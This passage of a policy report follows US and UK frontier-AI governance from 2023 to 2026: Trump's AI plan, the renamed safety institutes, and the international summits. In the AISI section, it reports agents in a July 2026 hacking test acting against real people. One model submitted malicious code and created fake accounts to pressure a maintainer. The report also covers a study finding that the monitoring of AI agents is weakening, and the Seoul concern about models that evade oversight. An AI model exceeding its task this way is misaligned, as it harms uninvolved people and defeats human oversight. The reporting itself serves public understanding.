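- *Weapons and cyberattacks.* CAISI, as the administration had renamed the US AISI in June, would lead tests of frontier models for national security risks, in partnership with the developers. The plan warns that the most powerful systems may soon help people to mount cyberattacks or to make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons.
- *Interpretability*, which is research into why a model produces the output it does. The Pentagon's research agency DARPA would run a programme on this, on ways of keeping AI systems under control, and on making them harder to trick. The stated reason, that the inner workings of frontier systems "are poorly understood", could have come from Sunak's discussion paper.
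- *Biosecurity.* Institutions with federal research money would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen both the sequences and the customers. Biden's order had suggested that suppliers could simply attest that they followed the rules. Trump's officials wanted "enforcement mechanisms" instead, which on paper is stricter.
- *Security and incidents.* Agencies would help companies to protect their AI from hackers and insiders, and would prepare to respond when AI systems fail.

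Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan* treats many of these provisions as part of an emerging bipartisan consensus, and calls the rules on state funding and "objective" models the divisive part. That is a fair reading of the frontier chapters. Withers had been unsure whether the testing centre would survive the change of government, but thought the plan gave it a central role.

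But the safety proposals were all addressed to federal agencies. Testing would be voluntary for developers, and the plan does not restore the duty to report. Janet Egan, also of CNAS, thought that voluntary help with security might not be enough in the longer term and that the government might eventually need to impose requirements.

The Trump administration also pays less attention to loss of control than Biden did. In his order, Biden named evasion of human control as a defining danger and asked developers about self-replication. The plan's chapter on security testing lists weapons, cyberattacks and "novel security vulnerabilities". The plan includes research on controlling AI, but the reason given is that the armed forces cannot rely on unpredictable systems.

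### What agencies had done by late 2026

The administration moved quickly on deregulation. Trump signed an order on ideological bias in government AI the day the plan came out, and in December 2025 he signed another against state AI laws. The administration's record is less consistent on research programmes and testing, which need money and specialist staff, whereas orders like these need little more than instructions to officials.

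The administration went furthest on testing. CAISI evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025, as the plan had recommended. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the administration's "first direct engagement with pre-deployment evaluation". That gives too little credit to the plan, which had recommended testing with developers a year earlier, although its recommendations had not included access to models before release.

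McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* reports that the order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency 60 days to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities. Participating companies give the government up to 30 days with any model that passes a secret threshold before releasing it to selected partners. The first draft asked for 90 days. The White House postponed a signing ceremony in May over worries about competitiveness and then shortened the period, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

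The new system is much less open than Biden's, since the 2026 threshold is secret and his order published its own. Mingyan Liu, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects that the NSA's director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. Officials finished the framework in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

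By November 2026 the centre that the plan had put in charge of testing had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). The White House had also asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). It is unclear whether DARPA's interpretability programme or the enforceable rule on DNA screening ever got under way. In May 2025 Trump had ordered officials to revise or replace Biden's screening framework within 90 days, so biosecurity policy was already unsettled when the plan appeared.

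### How far was it a reversal?

| | Biden, from October 2023 | Trump, 2025 | Trump, by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty | Developers above 10^26 operations had to report training plans, security and test results | None | None; developers may volunteer models for review before release |
| Testing | Agencies built tests for weapons and cyber risks; companies reported their own results | CAISI to test for similar risks, with developers' consent | Classified test of hacking abilities; the NSA decides which models count |
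| Standards | NIST guidance on red-teaming and AI risk | NIST keeps the job but drops misinformation, diversity and climate change | The testing centre has stopped publishing research |
| Biosecurity | DNA screening as a condition of research grants, with suppliers attesting to it | Same condition, with enforcement | Unclear whether enforcement exists |
| Language | "Safe, secure, and trustworthy" | "Dominance" and winning a race | "Innovation and security" |

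"Reversal" is accurate for obligations, because Trump abolished the only federal duty on frontier developers. The duty was small, well short of the licence that Altman had requested in 2023. But it might have led to more, since Biden had asked Homeland Security how to regulate risky models. The plan's claim that the order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime" is therefore partly fair, though the regime might not have been onerous.

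NIST and its testing centre kept most of their work on frontier models in 2025, and the administration's AI plan gave the centre new tasks. The centre weakened in 2026, at a time when officials were becoming more worried about dangerous models, and part of its role went to security agencies.

The language changed most, though selectively. Trump's officials dropped discrimination and misinformation as official concerns but kept biological weapons and cyberattacks. The later chapters of the administration's AI Action Plan show that the government had not given up on catastrophic risk, although the speeches and the titles of the orders gave that impression.

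Events in 2026 complicate even the verdict on obligations. Executive Order 14409 rules out compulsory licensing. Yet in mid-June the Commerce Department used an export-control directive to make Anthropic take two of its strongest models offline, according to 高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Later that month, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to partners that officials approved individually. Five Democratic senators complained that companies needed clear rules rather than shifting instructions. By the summer of 2026, developers no longer had to report to the government as Biden's order had required, but the government was holding back models, which that order had given it no means to do.

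## What changed when the British and American safety institutes were renamed?

In February 2025 Britain's technology secretary renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). In June the US commerce secretary turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Neither institute had ever had the power to compel developers to do anything, so the renamings removed no obligations. They could change only which risks the staff studied, who they worked with and what they published. In Britain the work on catastrophic risk continued and probably grew, but the institute's remit no longer included bias. The American centre continued testing for weapons and cyber risks, but it also took on tasks related to economic competition with China.

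### Britain drops bias and keeps loss of control

Sunak's government created the British institute from its taskforce in November 2023. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, writes that its main subjects were AI's use in making chemical or biological weapons and the possibility of humanity losing control of a superintelligent system. The institute also worked on societal risks such as misinformation and bias, which Sunak had asked it to do, and had invited grant applications on those risks.

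Peter Kyle, Labour's technology secretary, had wanted binding rules for AI companies while in opposition. He announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, days after Britain had declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* lists the risks the institute would study: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office. The institute would also assess frontier AI with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the research arm of the Ministry of Defence. It would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

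Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and Ian Hogarth, still its chair, said the focus had been on security from the start. Meyer cited the earlier grants as evidence against this. The announcement also left out loss of control, and Meyer concluded that the institute no longer appeared to focus on it.

After the British institute was renamed, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, still expected it to deal with more than the misuse of AI. In a written statement of 24 February, reproduced in the UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), he cited the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the science led by Yoshua Bengio. He warned that risks might come from people misusing AI and also "from the models themselves", and he called the institute critical to dealing with them. Kyle (2025) repeated the warning in a letter of the same day to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons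 science committee, and added that he had told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, open or closed.

The claim that things "won't change" does not hold for bias. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body in London, told Meyer it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for the harms it had once asked the institute to tackle. Kyle told Parliament that his department dealt with them elsewhere, through a grant scheme called the Fairness Innovation Challenge and its work on AI assurance, which means checking that AI products are trustworthy. A grant scheme is a poor substitute for scientists who can examine models before release, although the institute had never put most of its effort into bias.

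### What AISI did under its new name

In July 2025, five months after Munich, the institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund that began with about £15 million. Alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably do what their makers intend, so it directly addresses loss of control. Its partners included Canada's AI safety institute, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business.

AISI published its first public overview, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, that December. The report still describes its subject as "AI safety and security research" and draws on two years of work with more than 30 frontier systems. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists the fields covered as cyber security, biology and chemistry, safeguards, autonomous behaviour and human influence.

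The institute's work on human influence is close to one of the societal subjects that Meyer thought it had dropped. Its researchers ran large experiments on how chatbots persuade people and published the results in *Science*. In June 2026 AISI released RealityTest, which measures, in five languages, whether AI systems identify themselves as AI when a user asks. So the institute stopped studying bias but kept studying manipulation and deception, which can do damage on a large scale.

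AISI's most striking evidence on loss of control came from an accident. In July 2026 its staff were measuring how well AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, could hack. They gave the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. In a small number of runs, the agents acted against real people unconnected to the test. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reported that this did no real-world harm. Its researchers then investigated why the model had ignored the limits of its task.

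The institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes that followed: tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring of each test and a review of how staff design the tests. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped, and most testing resumed around the start of October. The episode is embarrassing for a security institute, but it also gave AISI a real case of an AI system exceeding its instructions, which ministers could discuss only as a possibility in 2023.

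On 2 December 2026 the institute published a study of whether people can still catch such behaviour. Because nobody can guarantee that an agent will do as intended, developers often set a second model to watch it. This monitor reads the agent's actions, its written reasoning or both, and can block a harmful step before the agent takes it. In May, AISI had predicted that the conditions for this oversight would erode without intervention. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) tracked those conditions in tests of unreleased models and found many of them weakening, some faster than expected. It also states that "alignment is not solved".

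The budget of the British institute, AISI, does not suggest decline either. ABC News puts the American centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's, which implies roughly $80 million for AISI. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026), Luke Cavanaugh and Harry Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release and with attracting leading technical staff on lower pay than companies offer. They also note that several other national institutes use Inspect, AISI's free software for running tests.

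AISI's main weakness was its access to models. It has no legal right to see them, and only legislation could give it one, but ministers have kept delaying their AI bill. In September 2026 the White House's cyber office asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until US agencies had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a senior official's explanation: "Because they're American companies". By then Anthropic had released its Mythos 5.1 model to a group of American organisations without giving it to AISI.

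The Trump administration soon changed its mind, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days without access. The interruption was short, but a longer one would mean losing results like those of the monitoring study, which came from pre-release tests.

### The American institute becomes CAISI

The US AISI began with a purpose much like the British institute's. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* says that in March 2024 Elizabeth Kelly, its first director, spoke of reducing the risks of AI models and of watermarking AI-made material so that people can identify it. Her staff also worked closely with allied governments. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute evaluate their major models. Late that year, the US and British institutes jointly tested a model from each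 company before release and published the results.

Kelly left in February 2025. On 3 June Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, announced the new name in far more hostile terms than Kyle had used. He said officials had for too long used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", and that these standards would no longer limit innovators.

The duties set out in the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) differ less from the old institute's than the new name suggests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests for national security risks, concentrating on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would stay inside NIST and help industry write voluntary standards. The list omits watermarking,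 misinformation and loss of control. Officials could cite the word "demonstrable" to justify leaving out loss of control, since much of that danger lies in systems that developers have not yet built.

Several of the other duties were about rivalry. CAISI would compare American AI with that of adversaries, track how widely people used foreign systems and look for backdoors, which are hidden ways for an outsider to control a system. It would also "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. This last task is odd for a testing laboratory, because finding a serious danger in an American model gives foreign regulators a reason to act, and CAISI now had to argue against those regulators.

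### How CAISI used its new remit

CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models show how it used testing to track competition as well as safety. The first, in September 2025, covered DeepSeek's models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that they were behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption, and raises concerns about censorship. Security is a proper subject for a safety institute, but cost and adoption measure success in the market.

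CAISI's later evaluations acknowledged Chinese progress as well as American leads. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November 2025, NIST described it as the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release but still behind the leading American ones. The evaluators also saw more Chinese AI companies near the frontier.

Both institutes tested another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in 2026. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* puts it about 8 months behind the frontier on a broad set of tests. AISI found that, on hacking ability alone, DeepSeek V4 Pro and another open model matched closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, down from a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The two results are compatible because the tests covered different abilities. The British finding is more worrying for security because dangerous abilities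 are reaching open models sooner after they appear in closed ones.

CAISI's access to American models improved, at least on paper. On 5 May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. It had also renegotiated the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. This brought the total to five major developers, up from the two that Kelly's institute had announced.

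Under the May agreements, officials can test models before and after release, and companies may supply versions with reduced safeguards or none, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. These versions matter because an ordinary model may refuse a question about making a pathogen, in which case the tester learns little about whether it could answer.

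The centre lacked the means to do much with this. Congress gave it up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same ceiling the US AISI had in 2024. Its staff shrank by an unknown number, and in April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, who had praised independent measurement when announcing the May agreements, resigned after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, took over as acting director.

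By August members of Congress were asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. By then OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. Some observers thought its new informal reporting line to the White House might bring it both. Others feared officials would alter or soften its findings to suit the industry. Outsiders cannot check either view while the centre publishes nothing.

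The centre has more support in Congress than its budget suggests. In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for Jay Obernolte's bill to give the centre a basis in law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Obernolte called that insufficient and proposed $100 million, which would have put the centre's funding above AISI's, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right amount. He also withdrew a proposal to lift a cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire.

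The bill would also rename the centre as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The administration has since chosen a different name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred term for AI. The office has had three names in three years, and its funding has hardly changed.

### The network of institutes

The British and American institutes were meant to be the centre of an International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which governments agreed to form at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The network would let their scientists develop tests together instead of each starting from nothing. Its members first met in San Francisco that November, with the United States as chair. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar bodies in ten other countries, including France and Japan, many of which had British help.

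In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" too and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The new name describes methods and doesn't mention danger. That probably made it easier for the United States to stay, since CAISI's remit includes developing ways to test AI as well as fighting foreign regulation. The drawback is that the network has less to say about what its members should do when a test goes badly.

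Much of Britain's cooperation now happens through agreements with individual countries. In May 2026 AISI agreed to share research findings and good testing practice with Australia's institute, and in June Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on understanding and managing the risks of advanced AI. Not every government avoided the word "safety". Australia announced its institute in late 2025, after both renamings, and called it the AI Safety Institute.

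### Did "security" protect the work or narrow it?

A defender of the new names can argue that they saved the institutes. By 2025 many American conservatives associated AI safety with censorship, as Lutnick's statement shows, and an institute that studied bias or misinformation was easy to attack. Few politicians of any party object to stopping biological weapons. Officials could keep testing frontier models by dropping the contested subjects and describing the rest as security work.

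The new name may have helped the American institute politically. CAISI survived the change of government, even though the new administration cancelled the order behind much of Biden's AI policy. It also gained a prominent place in the administration's AI plan and won a unanimous committee vote. But the name doesn't fully explain this support, since Republicans had backed a similar testing centre in 2024, when "safety" was still in the institute's title. Nor did the new name bring CAISI money or a lasting director.

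In Britain the argument is harder to test, because nobody in government was threatening to close the institute. The risk was that Washington could discourage American companies from sharing their models with it. Meyer saw the renaming as part of a British effort to align with Trump. If so, it earned limited goodwill, since the White House still interrupted access to models in 2026, on security grounds. Once officials treat a model as a matter of national security, they have a reason to keep it from foreigners, including allies.

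Critics argue that "security" ties the work to defence and leaves out people whom AI harms in ordinary ways. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, saw the British partnership with the defence laboratory as a turn towards military uses of AI. She welcomed the chance that AISI would examine the dangers of those uses, but feared that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" would lead to systems being certified before they were ready. She also wanted evaluators kept apart from industry partnerships. On the day of the renaming, Kyle also announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using its chatbot Claude in public services.

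Khlaaf's concern about independence is reasonable, because AISI still depends on the goodwill of companies it tests. But its publications since then do not look like superficial approval. The institute described in detail how an Anthropic model had misbehaved, admitted its own part in the incident and warned that monitoring was getting harder. Its public work on persuasion and alignment also goes well beyond defence. Its work with the defence laboratory may be different, and governments rarely publish such work.

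The criticism that the institutes narrowed their work applies more to the American centre. Its remit left out loss of control, and its best-known public evaluations after the renaming were of Chinese models, whereas its predecessor had published tests of American models in 2024. The May 2026 agreements could have corrected that imbalance, but the centre stopped publishing within about three months of signing them.

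## How did the international AI summits move away from safety?

Governments also discussed frontier AI at four international summits between November 2023 and February 2026. At the first, at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries including the United States and China agreed that AI could do catastrophic harm. At the fourth, in New Delhi, 87 countries endorsed a declaration that does not contain the words "risk" or "safety". France had begun moving the summits' focus away from safety by May 2024, before Donald Trump won the presidential election, though pressure from his administration probably contributed to the shift. In November 2026 France convened a smaller group, without the United States or China, to discuss safety again.

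| Summit | Host's aims | Who signed | Catastrophic risk in the text | Company promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Next steps for safe development of frontier AI | 28 countries and the EU | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Ten companies backed work with governments on safety testing |
| AI Seoul Summit, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU; ministers of 27 countries and the EU | "Severe risks" from weapons and from models that evade oversight | 16 companies would publish safety frameworks |
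| AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 | Innovation, investment, jobs, culture and the environment | About 60 countries and organisations, without the US or UK | None | Mainly investment |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, February 2026 | Economic and social development | 87 countries, the EU and a UN fund | None | Mainly investment |

### Bletchley Park: agreement on the danger

The British hosts limited their summit to 100 people from 30 countries, according to *France’s AI Action Summit*, an account by the Washington think tank CSIS. The *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) lists their aim as identifying the next steps for developing frontier AI safely.

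*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) states that the most capable models might do catastrophic harm, "either deliberate or unintentional". It expresses particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and also mentions problems of control. By agreeing to it, 28 states accepted the outline of the case Sunak had made in his speech a week earlier.

The signatories promised only to study the risks together and write their own national policies, which could differ with "national circumstances". They also expected to hold more summits under the name "AI Safety Summit". China's signature was a diplomatic success, but it did not bring China into the practical work. *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement from the second day, lists the leaders of ten countries and the EU alongside ten AI companies, but not China.

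### Seoul: a plan for thresholds

South Korea and Britain co-chaired the next summit and added innovation and inclusivity to its goals. But ministers were more specific about frontier risk than anyone had been at Bletchley. In a statement published with *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), they described two ways a model could pose "severe" risks. It might give terrorists or other non-state groups meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight by deceiving people, getting round its safeguards or copying itself without permission.

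The ministers then agreed to work with companies, academics and civil society to identify thresholds at which these risks became severe, and they hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. In its press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, the UK government called this the first agreement among countries to develop shared risk thresholds. China took part in the discussions but is not on the list of signatories.

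A threshold here is a level of danger, fixed in advance, at which somebody has to act. Governments might agree, for example, that a model crosses the threshold if people without specialist training can use the model to complete most of the steps in making a known pathogen. Testers could then check any company's model against the same standard. Without a shared threshold, each developer decides for itself how much danger to accept.

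Developers did agree at Seoul to make that decision in public. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, among them OpenAI, Google, Meta, the French company Mistral and China's Zhipu.ai. The text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), asks each company to publish a safety framework before the French summit. The framework has to cover a sequence of steps:

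1. Assess the risks of a frontier model before release and, where appropriate, before and during training.
2. Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how the company chose them and give examples.
3. Explain how the company will keep risks below the thresholds, for instance by changing the model's behaviour or guarding its weights.
4. Decide in advance what to do if a model reaches a threshold. If nothing can bring the risk back down, the company must "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

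At Seoul, the companies agreed on paper that some models should not be built. This was new, since the White House commitments of 2023 included no test result that would make a company stop.

The commitments were still voluntary, and each company chose its own thresholds and judged whether it had crossed them. A company could change its approach if it explained why, and could withhold commercially sensitive details. The governments' plan would have addressed the biggest of these weaknesses by letting officials and outside experts compare a company's thresholds with a common one.

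### Paris: what became of the Seoul plan

In May 2024, leaders at the Seoul summit were already calling the next meeting the AI Action Summit. This was almost six months before the US election, so the new theme was a French choice and not a concession to Trump. President Emmanuel Macron wanted to present AI as an opportunity and France as a good place to invest in it. More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries attended the Paris summit, and Macron announced €109 billion of investment. Speakers at the opening told delegates that they could dismiss existential risk as science fiction, according to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary by the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh for the British defence think tank RUSI.

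Three pieces of work from the Seoul texts were due by the Paris summit. One was Yoshua Bengio's International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the Bletchley summit and was meant to establish what scientists know and where they disagree. Bengio presented an interim version at Seoul and published the full report, to which more than a hundred people contributed, a week before Paris. The report surveys what general-purpose AI can do, its risks and ways to reduce them.

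Companies had also promised safety frameworks. CSIS found that many signatories had complied, but none presented a framework at the official event. They showed off new products there instead.

At Paris, the governments did not produce the shared thresholds that were their own task, and the summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) did not take up the plan. Its signatories agreed to create a platform for public-interest AI and a network of observatories to study AI's effect on jobs. They also promised more work on AI's environmental impact, but without substantial commitments. CSIS considered the statement's concrete actions comparatively few.

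Safety researchers still met during the Paris summit, but mostly outside the main event. About 100 side events took place over ten days, some of them on loss of human control. Ó hÉigeartaigh says that companies' safety frameworks and new security threats were discussed in hastily arranged hotel meetings, and Bengio's report in a back room. Chinese experts came to Paris to call for cooperation on risk, and China announced a new body in response to calls for a Chinese safety institute. The scientific exchange begun at Bletchley therefore continued, but without the attention of the heads of government who could have acted on it.

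### Vance's speech and the two missing signatures

JD Vance, the US vice president, spoke to the summit on 11 February in his first foreign address since taking office. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety, according to Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He said American AI would remain the "gold standard" worldwide and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He also said AI had to be free of ideological bias and should make workers more productive without replacing them. The Spectator's *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU* opens with his best-known line, that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety".

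Most of Vance's examples of bad regulation had little to do with the risks that governments discussed at Bletchley, such as a model helping someone make a weapon. He attacked the EU's Digital Services Act for making American companies police misinformation, and its privacy law, the GDPR, for burdening small firms. He did not distinguish these laws from frontier safety rules, and treated caution about AI in general as a mistake. Macron publicly disagreed, telling the summit that AI needed rules to move forward.

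The United States then declined to sign the statement and gave no official reason, according to the Law Gazette. CSIS reports that American officials disliked the emphasis on multilateral cooperation and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a report in *The Times* that the Americans had insisted on leaving out existential risk, environmental harm and the United Nations. If that is right, the United States refused to sign even though the statement met its demand on existential risk.

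Britain gave nearly the opposite reason for refusing to sign the Paris statement. In the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, a government spokesperson said the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and avoided harder questions about national security. Downing Street denied that it was following Washington. In a letter to a member of the House of Lords that July, the minister Twycross (2025) gave the same explanation and added that Britain had agreed with much of the statement. Britain had signed separate agreements at Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity, so environmental language was probably not the reason it refused.

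Not everyone believed Britain's reason for refusing. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the BBC it was hard to see what exactly the government disagreed with. UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, cautiously welcomed the refusal, partly because it kept open the chance to work closely with American partners. Still, the reason Britain gave is consistent with Peter Kyle's decision to rename AISI a few days later.

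### Was Paris a loss?

In *The Paris Summit*, a commentary for the European Policy Centre in Brussels, Torchio (2025) called Macron's wider agenda commendable but objected that governments had made no substantial commitment on safety, even though they had Bengio's finished report. She blamed the race between the United States and China and feared a crisis of international cooperation. She advised Europe to stay in the summit series and keep enforcing its own laws.

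Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that France, by broadening the agenda, had dropped the one subject that leaders had no other regular place to discuss, which was the possibility that companies would succeed in building AGI. Bletchley had been unusual in taking that possibility seriously, and leaders of those companies were now forecasting success within a few years. Governments were already discussing development, rights and the sharing of AI's benefits at the UN, the OECD and the G20.

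In *The Paris AI Summit*, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green of Oxford welcomed the change. They thought the earlier summits had spent too much time on existential threats, and preferred the Paris statement's focus on human rights, inclusion, sustainability and the future of work. They agreed with Vance that large companies often call for safety rules that would keep out competitors. They thought helping workers would require stronger unions, action against monopolies and an end to treating all AI regulation as safety regulation. But they were unhappy with the summit as a whole because the leading democracies had failed to agree on a common approach.

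MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, was blunter in *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* (2025). He considers extinction a science-fiction fear that politicians were too embarrassed to endorse but too nervous to dismiss. He still wanted governments to test models for help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, disinformation and bias, so he disagreed with Bletchley mainly about loss of control. His argument on that point is weaker now, given how agents behaved in AISI's tests of July 2026.

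Ó hÉigeartaigh's essay argues convincingly, against those who welcomed the broader agenda, that speakers at Paris also said little about present harms. The short list of concrete actions supports him. Governments gave up the work on thresholds, and workers and minorities gained only an observatory network and some general principles. The Oxford authors could fairly answer that the problem was poor follow-through, not the agenda, but the Paris statement would then be a weak example of what a broader agenda can achieve.

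The two camps were closer on what to do next than their essays suggest. Ó hÉigeartaigh did not want the Indian summit to return to catastrophic risk, because he thought that mixing extreme risks with inclusion and growth would produce weak results on all of them. He proposed a separate process on the security of the most advanced models. A narrow process would also require less of an American government that disliked regulation. But security officials and a few companies would dominate the discussions, much as they did in the arrangement that Tasioulas and his co-authors wanted to leave behind.

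### New Delhi: everyone signs

India, which had co-hosted the Paris summit, held the next one in February 2026. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) notes that it was the first in the Global South and reports a $200 billion boost for India. The hosts wanted to shift the emphasis from frontier risks to uses of AI that promote growth, inclusion and sustainability, according to *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (The Week, 2026).

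The *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), published in full by the Embassy of India in Belgrade, covers access to computing, skills, science, energy and social programmes, and uses the word "voluntary" ten times. Its closest reference to frontier risk is a remark that understanding "the potential security aspects remains important", followed by approval of "industry-led voluntary measures".

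These priorities are defensible. Few signatories have a company that could build a frontier model, and for most, affordable computing power and reliable electricity are more immediate concerns. But the United States, Britain and China also signed, and all three had warned in 2023 of catastrophic harm.

Britain's signature of the New Delhi text also casts doubt on its explanation for refusing to sign in Paris in 2025. Ministers said the Paris statement was vague about governance and weak on national security, yet the New Delhi text is no clearer on governance and has hardly anything on security. The obvious difference is that the United States signed this time. This suggests that security was not the deciding consideration, though it does not prove that Britain had been following the Americans, since governments change their minds about what is worth a diplomatic dispute.

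### The Paris Call and the UN request

Macron returned to the subject on 9 November 2026 with a declaration that had safety in its title. In Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories say they want advanced AI that is "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all". In Government.nl's copy, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), they call the risks of frontier models "inherently global" and say no state or company can manage them alone. The same opening paragraphs praise AI as a driver of economic progress, so France had kept its 2025 theme.

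Six countries initially signed the declaration on AI safety: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026) also lists four civil society organisations and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, and reports that others may still join. The United States and China were not on the list, and neither were Google, Meta and Amazon, which had all signed the Seoul commitments. Britain was also missing, though it wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026).

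The signatories of the Paris Call promised mechanisms for shutting down AI systems, external testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that they set no deadlines and no common limits on risk, and that the French safety group CeSIA thought the text was too weak. Ministers at Seoul had hoped to propose common limits by February 2025. The Paris Call revived the concern behind that plan, but involved far fewer governments.

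Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026) reports that two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, made a more ambitious request, asking countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. He cannot compel them. The declarations from the four summits and the Paris Call are not binding either, so any legal duties on frontier developers have to come from national governments or the EU.

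## Did governments outside the United States follow its retreat?

Other governments copied Washington's language more readily than its policy. The European Union kept its frontier safety duties, the strictest in the world, and could enforce them from August 2026, days after it postponed its rules on many other uses of AI. South Korea brought weaker duties into force in January 2026. Japan and Canada had largely turned away from regulation before Trump took office, and China kept its own system of checks. American influence is clearest in Britain, where Labour promised a frontier AI law in 2024 and has still not introduced one.

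### Europe's duties for frontier models

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Most of it regulates particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, but one chapter regulates general-purpose models themselves. It places the heaviest duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The European Commission's examples, reported by Asianet Newsable, include making it easier to develop chemical or biological weapons and losing control of a model.

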